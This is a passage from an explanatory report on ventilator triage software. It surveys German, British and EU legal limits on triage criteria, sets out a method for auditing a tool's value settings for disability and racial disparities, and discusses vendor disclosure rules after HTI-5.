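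Newer models have had only partial testing. The three studies of triage attributes used models released in 2024 or earlier. Yamin and colleagues tested several models from 2026 and found that the more capable ones usually followed instructions better, so current models are probably more accurate than the figures for GPT-4o and Llama suggest. But their study measured only one trade-off in emergency referrals and did not test moral desert, fairness or competition for a ventilator. Companies have already released newer versions of some of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested.

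*Simulating Ethics* (2025) presents an invented scenario in which an English health system with three hospital trusts has 32 ventilators and expects 58 adults to need one within 72 hours. Language models play panel members who debate possible allocation rules and vote for one. An independent committee would then make the decisions about individual patients. This is safer than using a language model to rank patients, because officials can read, test and reject the proposed rule before anyone needs a ventilator.

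## Limits on triage criteria in Germany, Britain and the European Union

Hospitals outside the United States can buy the same triage software, but different laws govern its settings. Germany's constitutional court ordered lawmakers to protect disabled patients and later struck down the law they passed. In Britain, a dispute over a frailty score ended within days, before it reached a judge. The European Union regulates how companies build triage software and how hospitals use it, but does not set the criteria for ranking patients.

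### Germany's duty to protect disabled patients

When the pandemic began, Germany had no statute on who should get intensive care in a shortage. Doctors relied on legally non-binding recommendations from the German Interdisciplinary Association for Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine (DIVI). Eight people with disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that doctors would read their impairments as signs of a poor prognosis. The court ruled in their favor in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021), holding that lawmakers, by failing to act, had violated the constitution's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability. It published the order on December 28 (press release, *Der Gesetzgeber muss Vorkehrungen zum Schutz behinderter Menschen*, 2021).

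The German court held that the state must protect disabled people from discrimination by others, including private hospitals, when their lives are at risk and they cannot protect themselves. This duty goes further in one respect than American statutes, which forbid hospitals and states to discriminate but do not require a legislature to write a triage law.

The court accepted the chance of surviving the acute illness as a triage criterion because it does not involve judging what a life is worth. It objected to using long-term survival as a criterion because disabled people with shorter life expectancies, real or assumed, would regularly lose priority, and the aim of triage would become "maximising human lifespans as such."

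DIVI's recommendations ruled out ranking patients by disability, but the Federal Constitutional Court still found them risky. The recommendations treated other illnesses and frailty as signs of poor prospects without making it clear enough that only survival of the acute illness mattered. They also referred to a frailty scale developed for other purposes, on which people who need daily help because of a disability might rate as more frail.

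The judges left the remedy to lawmakers, who could set criteria, require several people to make each decision, demand written records or improve training. Lawmakers also had to protect other patients' lives and let doctors act quickly.

### The survival-only law of 2022

Germany's parliament chose to set triage criteria in Section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The section took effect on December 14, 2022, according to *Stellungnahme zur Verfassungsbeschwerde IfSG*, a brief from BAGSO, an association of older people's organizations. It applied when a communicable disease had at least partly caused a shortage of intensive care, and it then covered every patient who needed that care, infected or not.

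Doctors could allocate treatment only by a patient's current, short-term probability of survival, so the weight b on life expectancy was zero. Two experienced intensive care doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). If they disagreed, a third doctor joined them and the majority decided. A program could have advised these doctors but not replaced them.

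The law also covered a case that American regulators left open, in which a neuromuscular disease puts Patient B's chance of survival five percentage points below Patient A's. Under the wording printed in Deutsche Apotheker Zeitung, a pharmacy journal, doctors could count an accompanying illness only if it "substantially" reduced the chance of surviving the current one. Five points is arguably not substantial, in which case A and B would have tied. But the law gave no percentage, so a programmer would have had to choose the cutoff.

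Its treatment of age was less clear. The same passage barred criteria that do not affect short-term survival, "in particular" disability, age, remaining life expectancy, frailty and quality of life. Under a strict reading, doctors could never consider age, but under a looser one they could whenever it affected survival. The AWMF, Germany's umbrella body for medical societies, had objected to this sentence in the draft and wanted it deleted, citing evidence that age can affect survival, as can frailty in people over 65. The Rochester data support the objection on age. A German hospital could have used a model with an age input only under the looser reading.

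The law also exempted treatment that a hospital had already allocated, so doctors could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival, a practice that Germans call ex-post triage.

### The 2025 ruling and what applies now

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the law as a restriction on their professional freedom. The constitutional court agreed on September 23, 2025, and published its decision on November 4. It declared section 5c incompatible with Article 12 of the constitution and void, according to the official notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025).

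The ruling depended on which legislature may regulate triage. Article 12 protects a doctor's freedom to decide whether and how to treat a patient, and only a valid law can restrict that freedom. The federal parliament may pass measures against communicable diseases, but the judges limited that power to preventing or containing disease. In the passages quoted in Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case note for law students, they reasoned that a triage rule does neither, because it governs how doctors handle a shortage that the disease has already caused.

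The court also found that no other federal power covered Section 5c. The power over public welfare does not extend to health care in general. Section 5c did not count as contract law, because it also applied to unconscious patients who had not agreed to anything. The court saw no reason why the states could not write workable rules themselves, even though a pandemic crosses state borders. Two of the eight judges dissented.

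The court found that the federal government had no power to legislate on this, so it did not decide whether the survival criterion or the ban on ex-post triage was acceptable in itself. The ruling therefore does not support a hospital that wants to weigh life expectancy. The 2021 decision still stands, and the Library of Congress notes that lawmakers must still protect disabled patients.

For now they have no specific statute to protect them. The ruling was retroactive, so the law is treated as if it had never been in force. In December 2025, Berlin's government answered *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), a question from Wahlen, a member of the city's parliament. The government concluded that the states now have the power to legislate and said that all 16 should have the same rules. When asked which guidelines would apply in the meantime,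 it named none and replied that Berlin had no such shortage.

On June 10 and 11, 2026, the state health ministers agreed that Germany needs a statute that protects disabled people and gives doctors legal certainty, according to the minutes of their conference, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026). They also decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states can pass one or it has to be federal. Germany does not appear to have passed a replacement, so a hospital facing a shortage today would have to rely on the constitution, general law and non-binding medical recommendations.

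Disability groups want the next law to be stricter. The German Disability Council asked for hospital representatives to speak for disabled patients in triage decisions in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* of April 22, 2026. It also opposed comparing the survival chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving intensive care. A, B and C would then rank equally, although C's chance is 0.65. The council did not propose a way to choose between them. A lottery for a single ventilator would save about 73 people in 100 such cases, compared with 80 if A always got it.

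### The frailty score in Britain

A frailty scale had already caused a dispute in Britain. On March 20, 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, published a rapid guideline on critical care for adults during the pandemic. In it, NICE told hospitals to assess every adult on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale, whatever their age.

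The Clinical Frailty Scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), and its levels depend heavily on how much help a person needs. Level 5 describes people who need help with tasks such as managing money and heavy housework, and level 6 adds help with keeping house and bathing. Under NICE's flowchart, doctors were to question whether critical care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or more. A healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability who needed help with money, shopping and bathing could score 6, although needing that help does not show that she is more likely to die of pneumonia.

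Disability charities objected, and the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen threatened to take NICE to court for discrimination. NICE revised the guideline on March 25, five days after publishing it. Doctors were no longer to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability such as cerebral palsy, a learning disability or autism, but to assess these patients individually. The revised flowchart set the age threshold at 65. NICE moved the advice into its general COVID-19 guideline in 2021.

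Like the Southwest Texas guideline, the revision replaced the score for these patients with clinical judgment instead of correcting the score. Software could follow the British rule only if the patient's record listed the disability and showed that it was stable.

The revision also meant that doctors would assess some similar patients differently. Suppose two people aged 70 both need help with bathing, one because of cerebral palsy and the other because of slowly worsening arthritis. Doctors would score only the person with arthritis. The best defense of this difference is that growing dependence in old age often reflects declining health, which can affect survival, while a lifelong need for help usually does not.

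The case never reached court, so it set no precedent. The guideline covered whether critical care was likely to help a particular patient, but it was not a full triage rule because it did not rank patients against each other for the last ventilator.

### Triage systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies directly in Germany and the other member states but not in Britain. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems." A program that ranks critically ill patients for ventilators fits that phrase well, although a company could argue that the phrase covers only sorting patients on arrival at an emergency department.

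Companies can avoid the high-risk label for some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and predicting patients' survival from their health records to rank them very probably counts as profiling.

| Duty | Who must meet it | What it involves | Application to a ventilator tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Developer | Relevant data that represent the intended patients and setting well enough | Test a model trained in New York on patients like those in Berlin |
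| Bias checks | Developer | Look for biases that could harm health or fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, then reduce them | Compare predicted and observed deaths by disability, age and ethnicity |
| Human oversight | Developer and hospital | A design that lets trained staff understand, override and stop the system | Let doctors reject a ranking, and give them time to do so |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Public hospitals and private ones that provide public services | Before first use, describe who could be harmed, how, and what the hospital will do about it | Name the patients who lose priority under the chosen value setting |

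These duties were originally to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, adopted that year, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Much triage software is also a medical device, and for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. But triage systems are also listed separately, so the earlier date should still apply to a ventilator tool. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly.

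The listing also determines whether a hospital needs a fundamental rights assessment, because the Act requires none for software that is high-risk only as a medical device. The assessment has no exact American equivalent, since section 92.210 does not prescribe a document. A European hospital that needs the assessment must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment when the facts in it change. Raising b from 0 to 0.3 would change who could be harmed, so the hospital should then update the assessment.

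A hospital that changes a system substantially can also take on the developer's duties. Whether adjusting a weight counts as a substantial change depends on what the developer planned for. If the developer's assessment covered every setting from 0 to 0.3, choosing 0.3 is ordinary use. A hospital that writes a new value instruction for a general language model is much more likely to take on those duties, especially if the model's maker never intended it for triage.

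Checking for bias requires data on the groups concerned, so the Act lets developers use sensitive information, such as health and ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This permission does not supply the data missing from hospitals' disability records.

EU discrimination law is also uneven. A directive from 2000 bans racial discrimination in health care, including neutral rules that put a racial group at an unjustified disadvantage, which American patients can seldom challenge under federal law. The EU has never adopted an equivalent directive on disability and age outside employment. Developers must still look for biases that could harm disabled and older patients' health or fundamental rights, but whether a particular weight in a triage tool is lawful depends mostly on national law.

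### Life expectancy, age and taking a ventilator away

The table compares the US federal position with those of Germany and Britain. The AI Act has no row because it neither requires nor forbids any of these criteria.

| Criterion | United States | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term life expectancy | Barred by most of the settlements, and by HHS's 2024 position where a disability shortens life | Barred by the 2022 law, now void; criticized by the court in 2021 | No specific ban; a hospital would have to justify the effect on disabled people |
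| Age | No cut-offs under several settlements; narrow exceptions in the regulations | Barred by the 2022 law, at least where it does not affect survival | Allowed only if proportionate to a legitimate aim |
| Taking a ventilator away for another patient | Allowed with limits | Barred by the 2022 law, now void; probably still unlawful | Allowed by doctors' professional guidance; untested in court |

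The three legal systems agree most on life expectancy, although Britain's Equality Act 2010 has no rule on it. A weight on life expectancy would put many disabled people at a disadvantage, so a British hospital would have to show that the weight was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A developer that wants to sell one tool in all three jurisdictions would be safest with b, the weight on life expectancy, fixed at zero.

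These jurisdictions differ more on age. The Equality Act lets a service provider treat people differently by age if it can justify doing so, but does not allow that defense for direct disability discrimination. The British Medical Association nevertheless advised in 2020 that a simple age cut-off would be unlawful. A provider using a survival model that includes age among many inputs has a reasonable defense in Britain and a narrower one in the United States. The model's legal position in Germany is uncertain because the 2021 decision concerned disability and the statute that mentioned age is void.

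The rules differ most on ventilators already in use. New York's guidelines let doctors move a ventilator after a scheduled reassessment, and the federal settlements limit the reasons for doing so but do not forbid it. The British Medical Association went further, advising that doctors might have to withdraw treatment from a patient who was stable or even improving if someone else had a better prognosis. In Germany, the end of the statutory ban did not make such withdrawals lawful. The German Ethics Council had concluded in March 2020, before the ban existed, that doctors may not end a treatment that is still medically justified to save someone else.

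Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a 0.10 chance of survival when Patient A arrives with a 0.80 chance. Germany's ban on reassigning ventilators would then reduce the expected number of survivors by 0.70. The ban also favors whoever arrives first, but it protects people like Patient B, whose disability might slow their recovery. A triage program that reassigns ventilators would need that function switched off in Germany, and its developer would have to repeat the survival tests without it.

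## How to audit a triage tool across its value settings

A triage tool may select different patients for treatment at each value setting, so testing it at one setting reveals little about the others. A hospital has to test every setting that someone could choose during a crisis. It can do most of the audit with old records before any shortage begins.

### List every setting and who can change it

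The auditor starts by listing everything that can alter the ranking. This includes the weights, exclusions, tie-breakers, cut-offs between bands, the divisor that scales life expectancy, the values the tool fills in for missing tests, the outcome the model predicts and the schedule for reassessing patients. For a language model, it also includes the full prompt, with any hidden instructions from the vendor. The auditor then records who can change each item, such as a vendor who updates the model remotely or a night-shift administrator with a password.

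The number of value settings grows quickly. Suppose a tool offers 21 values of b (the weight on life expectancy), three sets of SOFA cut-offs, four tie-breakers and two exclusion lists, one of them empty. That makes 504 value settings. Testing each one at five levels of shortage takes 2,520 runs, which is easy for a computer but produces more results than a committee can read.

### Remove the settings that the law bars

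The hospital can reject many settings before testing them, including any that exclude patients by diagnosis, apply an age cut-off, or give weight to long-term life expectancy, quality of life or expected treatment time. In the example, fixing b at zero and leaving the exclusion list empty cuts the 504 settings to 12. If one of the four tie-breakers favors patients with more years left to live, removing it leaves nine settings.

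A tool may still use a quantity after the control for it is removed from the screen. If the tool is supposed to rank by survival alone, its ranking should follow its own survival forecasts exactly, apart from ties. If an auditor finds a patient with a 0.70 forecast ranked above one with a 0.75 forecast, something other than the survival forecast is still affecting the ranking.

A hospital may still need to test a barred setting, for example if it used that setting in the past and needs to find out who lost priority, or if the vendor can't disable the setting.

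### Check the predictions for each group

A simple measure of calibration compares the deaths that happened with the deaths that the tool predicted:

calibration ratio = observed deaths ÷ sum of the patients' predicted risks

A ratio of 1 means the predictions were right on average, and a lower ratio means the tool overpredicted deaths. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 28% and a true risk of 20%, the ratio is 20 ÷ 28, or 0.71. The auditor should calculate it by disability, age and race, then repeat the calculation for patients near the cut-off, where a few points decide who gets a ventilator. A tool can be right on average for a group but wrong for these patients.

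When the ratio is off, the auditor looks for the measurement responsible, such as creatinine or a lifelong speech impairment that the software scored as new. The hospital then corrects that measurement for every affected patient, regardless of race. It should keep both the original and the corrected predictions, because comparing them shows how much of a disparity comes from error.

### Replay past patients at several levels of shortage

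In a replay, the auditor runs past patients through the tool in simulated shortages, with enough ventilators for, say, 95%, 80% and 50% of them. At each level, the auditor changes one weight at a time in small steps, because a patient who gets a ventilator at both ends of a weight's range can lose it in the middle.

Li and colleagues' simulator shuffles the order in which past patients arrive. This creates many plausible surges from one set of records, but it also breaks up clusters. If an outbreak in a group home sends ten disabled people to the hospital on the same day, they compete with each other for the same few machines. The auditor should therefore also run the simulation with patients arriving in their real order.

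The main measure of unequal access is the selection-rate ratio:

selection-rate ratio = (treated patients in the group ÷ all patients in the group) ÷ (treated patients in the comparison group ÷ all patients in the comparison group)

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has 100 ventilators for 200 patients, 40 of whom have disabilities. The auditor runs the tool with and without a weight on life expectancy.

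| Setting | Disabled patients treated | Other patients treated | Selection-rate ratio | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 18 of 40 (45%) | 82 of 160 (51%) | 0.88 | 70 |
| Survival and life expectancy | 10 of 40 (25%) | 90 of 160 (56%) | 0.44 | 71 |

Adding life expectancy saves one more life, but disabled patients then get ventilators less than half as often as other patients.

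### The four-fifths rule and its limits

The best-known threshold for this ratio is the four-fifths rule from employment law. In August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission, the Labor Department and the Justice Department issued joint guidelines on job tests, published as EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978). The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 80% threshold.

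By this test, the survival-only setting passes at 0.88 and the life-expectancy setting fails at 0.44. But the four-fifths rule isn't conclusive, even in hiring. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The rule refers to race, sex and ethnic group, so it doesn't cover disability or age. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed adverse impact in hiring software that uses AI, but no agency has made the four-fifths rule a standard for allocating ventilators.

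Its future in employment law is also doubtful. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. According to the employment law firm Ogletree, the EEOC projected in its agenda a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027.

The four-fifths rule can miss disparities when the shortage is mild, because most people in every group get treated and the ratio of selection rates stays close to 1 even if one group bears the whole burden. Suppose the hospital has 192 ventilators for the 200 patients, 40 of whom are disabled, and all eight patients who go without are disabled. The selection rate is 80% for disabled patients and 100% for the others, so the ratio is exactly 0.80, which passes. In Li and colleagues' tests, every triage rule passed, including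 the learned policy with a 12-point gap between white and Black patients.

An auditor should therefore also report denial rates. In the mild shortage, they are 20% for disabled patients and zero for other patients. With 100 ventilators, 75% of disabled patients and 44% of other patients do not get one under the life-expectancy setting. The four-fifths threshold is still useful for flagging results that need a closer look, but a hospital that treats 0.80 as a safe harbor could miss serious harm.

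### Separate prediction error from the value weight

A low ratio may mean that the tool underestimates disabled patients' chances, or that it estimates them correctly and then gives weight to something else. To tell which, the auditor reruns each setting with corrected predictions. Suppose the original tool scored some lifelong impairments as new brain failure, and correcting those scores gives the results below. The gap is the selection rate of other patients minus that of disabled patients.

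| Setting | Original predictions: disabled and other patients treated | Gap | Corrected predictions: disabled and other patients treated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 18 and 82 | 6.25 points | 20 and 80 | 0 points |
| Survival and life expectancy | 10 and 90 | 31.25 points | 14 and 86 | 18.75 points |

The total gap of 31.25 points under the life-expectancy setting splits as follows:

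value weight = corrected gap with life expectancy − corrected gap with survival only = 18.75 − 0 = 18.75

prediction error = original gap with life expectancy − corrected gap with life expectancy = 31.25 − 18.75 = 12.5

If the corrected gap had been above zero when the tool ranked patients only by survival, it would have been a third component of the total gap. It would have reflected both real differences in patients' chances of survival and the decision to rank by survival, since a lottery would leave no gap on average.

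The split depends on the order of the steps. An auditor who corrects the predictions first, while the tool still ranks by survival only, attributes 6.25 points to error. Adding life expectancy to the original predictions then accounts for the other 25. The two causes interact because an error can push patients close to the cut-off, where the weight on life expectancy easily displaces them. Averaging the two orders gives about 9 points for error and 22 for the weight. Under either order, most of the disparity comes from the decision to count life expectancy, and better data would not remove that part.

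The same runs show how many people lose out through error alone:

wrongly lowered priority = patients in the group whom the tool treats only when its predictions are corrected ÷ all patients in the group

If no disabled patient loses a ventilator through the correction, the figure is 2 of 40 (5%) under the survival-only setting and 4 of 40 (10%) when life expectancy is included. The auditor has to state the denominator to avoid the kind of confusion that surrounds the LAPS2 figures.

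### Small samples, overlapping groups and missing records

Forty disabled patients are too few for a precise result. If the hospital had allocated all 100 ventilators by lottery, disabled patients would have received 18 or fewer about 30% of the time, so the survival-only result could easily be chance. They would have received 10 or fewer, as they did when the tool counted life expectancy, in less than one lottery in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.60 to 1.28 with survival only and 0.26 to 0.77 with life expectancy. The tool therefore clearly fails the four-fifths test when it counts life expectancy, but there are too few data to show that it passes when it counts only survival.

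At a tenth of the size, with 10 ventilators for four disabled patients and 16 others, even a ratio of 0.44 would be weak evidence, because a lottery would give ventilators to at most one of the disabled patients about 29% of the time. To see how much the result depends on who happened to be in the hospital, the auditor can draw a new sample from the records for each run of the replay, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. Running the replay 1,000 times on the same patients doesn't show this. Small hospitals also need to pool records with other hospitals.

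An audit that checks one trait at a time can miss a disparity in a group defined by two traits. Suppose the survival-only setting treats the 200 patients as follows.

| Patients | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 2 of 10 (20%) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Not disabled | 28 of 50 (56%) | 54 of 110 (49%) | 82 of 160 (51%) |
| All | 30 of 60 (50%) | 70 of 140 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

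The ratio by race is exactly 1 and the ratio by disability is 0.88, yet only 20% of Black disabled patients get a ventilator. With ten people in that group, a lottery would produce a result this low about one time in 20. An auditor who checks 20 combinations should expect about one such result by chance, and so would need to review those patients' records and test the tool on more data before concluding that it is biased.

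Missing disability records can make a bad setting look better. Suppose the hospital's records identify only 30 of the 40 disabled patients, including all ten who got ventilators under the life-expectancy setting. The audit would count the ten unrecorded patients as not disabled and report ventilator rates of 33% for disabled patients and 53% for the rest. The ratio would be 0.63 instead of 0.44. An error in this direction is plausible because staff are unlikely to correct the score of a patient whose disability nobody recorded.

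To fill this gap, staff can ask each patient or family at admission how the patient usually functions. For old records, they can read a random sample of charts and estimate how many disabled patients the database misses. The auditor can then report the range of ratios consistent with the missing data.

### When fairness measures conflict

Even a perfectly calibrated tool can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness when groups have different chances of survival. In another invented case, a hospital has 150 ventilators for 200 patients, and its tool estimates each patient's chance of survival exactly. All 100 patients in group 1 have a 0.80 chance. In group 2, 50 patients have a 0.80 chance and 50 have a 0.40 chance.

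| Aim | Treated in group 1 | Treated in group 2 | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients with the best chances | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| Treat the same share of each group's potential survivors | 80 | 70 | 112 |
| Treat the same share of each group | 75 | 75 | 110 |

If the hospital aims to save the most lives, the selection-rate ratio is 0.50. Compared with that aim, treating 80% of the people in each group who would survive with a ventilator saves eight fewer lives, and equalizing selection rates saves ten fewer. More accurate prediction can't settle this conflict, because there is no prediction error to correct.

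The hospital should decide which measure takes priority before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can pick whichever measure makes its preferred setting look fair. For a tool that ranks patients by short-term survival, calibration is the best place to start, because miscalibration leads to deaths and has a clear remedy. The selection-rate ratio then shows how much burden remains after the correction. Whether that burden is acceptable is a value choice that the people who write the triage policy should make, not the auditor.

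### Change one detail in paired records

In a paired test, the auditor copies a patient's record, changes one detail and checks whether the patient's place in the queue changes. Changing the patient's race should have no effect. For disability, the fairest test adds a condition that has no bearing on short-term survival, such as lifelong deafness or an old amputation below the knee. If the patient's rank then falls, that is strong evidence of an error. Adding advanced muscular dystrophy is a less clear test because weak breathing muscles can affect survival from pneumonia.

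Age needs a different comparison because it also predicts death. Suppose changing a patient's age from 60 to 70 raises the tool's predicted risk of death by 12 percentage points, but the hospital's records show that the death rate among otherwise similar patients is only 7 points higher at 70 than at 60. The tool then overstates the effect of age by 5 points.

The auditor should convert each change in score into the number of places the patient moves in the queue. If 200 patients have survival forecasts spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of two percentage points moves a patient about ten places. If the tool is a language model, the auditor should also run it several times on the unchanged record, because its answers can vary even when the record is the same.

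A model with no race input automatically passes the race version of the paired test, even if it misreads the creatinine of many Black patients, because changing the race label doesn't change the laboratory result. The paired test therefore can't replace the calibration check.

### Search for an equally good setting with less disparity

To choose among the remaining settings, the auditor can find the one that saves the most lives, keep it and any others that come within a margin fixed in advance, and pick the one with the least disparity. The margin is itself a value weight. If it is one life per 100 ventilators, the hospital accepts up to one more death per 100 ventilators in exchange for fairer access.

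Under disparate-impact law, a practice can similarly be unlawful if an alternative would serve its purpose with less harm to a protected group. The Office of Legal Counsel interprets this test strictly in its opinion on employment. The passage quoted by the blog Religion Clause (2026) requires specific evidence of an available alternative that is "equally effective." A replay can supply such evidence, although the opinion doesn't concern health care.

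In the 200-patient case, the best alternative is to rank patients solely by their chance of survival, using corrected predictions. This treats 20 disabled patients and 80 others, for a ratio of 1. Suppose it also saves 71 lives, because the correction identifies two disabled patients with better chances of survival than the two people they replace. It then saves as many lives as the life-expectancy setting and removes the disparity.

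That alternative leaves very little reason to use the life-expectancy setting, which saved only one more life than the original survival-only setting. That difference could easily be chance. Suppose only eight disabled patients lose ventilators to eight others. If five of the disabled patients would have lived and six of their replacements do, the net gain is one life, with a 95% margin of about three fewer lives to about five more.

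There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the gain. The survival-only setting already picks the 100 patients with the best forecast chances, so if the forecasts are right, no other ranking of these 200 patients could be expected to save more lives. If the gain is real, the forecasts are wrong and life expectancy happens to correct part of the error, perhaps because it reflects age. The hospital should then improve the forecasts, within the legal limits on using age.

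A defender of the life-expectancy setting could stop arguing that it saves more lives and say that the aim was always to save more years of life. The setting probably does that, so the alternative doesn't fully replace it. In the United States, however, HHS has rejected that aim where a disability shortens a patient's life. Elsewhere, a hospital would have to argue that the extra years justify treating 14 disabled patients instead of 20, even with corrected predictions.

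Searching through many settings introduces error because the best of 12 results is usually partly due to luck. The auditor should choose the setting using half the records and check it on the other half.

### Lock, log and recheck the chosen setting

Once the hospital has chosen a setting, it should require two people to approve any change and keep a dated copy of the model, weights and prompt. For each decision, the log should record the patient's measurements, the forecast, the rank, the setting in use and who got the ventilator. The hospital needs to repeat the audit when the vendor updates the model, when doctors adopt a new score such as SOFA-2, or when a new disease changes who is likely to die. It also needs a tested paper rule to use if the software fails.

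Doctors can override the tool, so the final decisions need an audit too. Suppose the survival-only setting selects 18 disabled patients, but doctors expect six of them to do badly and give their ventilators to six non-disabled patients. The treated group then has 12 disabled and 88 non-disabled patients, and the ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.55. An audit of the software alone would miss this change. Overrides can also help, as when a doctor notices that the tool has mistaken a patient's usual condition for a new illness. The log should therefore give a reason for each override and identify which patient moved up and which moved down.

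Human reviewers can change many of an AI tool's decisions. In Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, software helps decide whether to approve a treatment before the program pays for it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human reviewers raised that to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. They could do so without taking treatment from anyone else, which a triage doctor can't do when every ventilator is in use.

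### What vendors must disclose after HTI-5

A hospital can't complete these steps without information from the vendor, and federal rules will soon require vendors to disclose less. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes," often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, these included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer tested and maintained it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

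ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, that removes both requirements. It takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to regularly review and update their source attributes and risk management. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model cards.

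Nonalgorithmic summarizes ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That objection is strong for triage, since nobody would expect a doctor to read about training data while assigning a ventilator.

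After December 28, the certification program will not require a vendor to disclose how a predictive triage tool works. The FDA may demand information about a tool it regulates as a medical device, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside health records fall outside its review. Section 92.210 will still require a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination. According to Crowell & Moring, HHS wrote that duty to work alongside ONC's disclosure rule and did not require hospitals to obtain developers' training data. A hospital will have to get the facts it needs through its contract with the vendor.

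The source attributes mostly covered how a tool makes predictions, so a hospital would have needed more than the model card anyway. A contract for a triage tool should cover at least the following.

| What the vendor should provide | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|
| All weights, scaling factors, exclusion codes and defaults for missing tests | List the real settings |
| The outcome that the model predicts, with its time limit | Reject a model trained on one-year survival |
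| Each patient's survival forecast, separate from the final rank | Check calibration and find hidden weights |
| Test results for disabled patients, and how the vendor identified them | Judge whether the tests cover the hospital's patients |
| A version that runs on old records | Replay past patients |
| Notice before any change to the model or prompt | Repeat the audit in time |

A vendor may refuse to disclose some details of a triage tool, calling them trade secrets. The hospital can often accept confidentiality about the model's internal design, because rerunning cases through the tool requires only its inputs and outputs. It shouldn't accept secret value weights, since it would then be rationing care by a policy it doesn't know.

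A hospital that builds its own tool has to write this documentation itself. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an AI governance handbook for academic medical centers, explains that the old rule effectively put such a hospital in the developer's position. It also requires source attributes when a center considers a new clinical tool. HTI-5 removes the federal mandate for source attributes, but a hospital can still require them.

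The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published the most widely applicable hospital guidance, the voluntary *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025). They recommend that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, protect patients' data and privacy, monitor quality, report safety problems confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff. They also encourage hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the tests reflect local patients. The guidance supports most of the audit, particularly the calibration checks and the monitoring after launch. But it covers clinical AI in general and doesn't explain how to compare value settings, so a hospital could follow it without learning who is worse off when b rises.

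### Whether audits by race invite race-based decisions

Federal officials now object that statistics about racial outcomes lead institutions to discriminate. When HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the director of OCR said the department would not pressure doctors to sort people by race "to satisfy a statistic." The Justice Department raised a similar objection to the EEOC's hiring guidelines. The concern is reasonable, because a hospital that finds a racial ratio of 0.79 can meet the four-fifths threshold by moving one or two patients, and it may be tempted to choose them by race.

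The objection is much weaker against measurement itself. Ogletree points out that an adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a theory of liability, so its results can also bear on a claim of intentional discrimination. A hospital that never measured disparities would be poorly prepared to answer such a claim. Employment experts in Maurer (2026), *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, similarly warned employers not to treat the federal change as permission to abandon these analyses. In triage, an unmeasured calibration error can also lead to deaths.

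The risk is greatest when a hospital searches for a setting with less disparity. Choosing a weight because it brings the racial ratio closer to 1 looks very much like tuning a neutral formula to reach a racial target. A hospital can reduce this risk by using race to find prediction errors and then correcting the underlying measurement for everyone. The staff who compare value settings would see lives saved and results by disability, but not results by race. A separate group would check the racial results afterward and could ask for another search for errors, but it could not choose the setting. No court has ruled on this arrangement, and an opponent could still argue that the hospital ran the second search because of race. The hospital could answer that it changed only measurements that were wrong.

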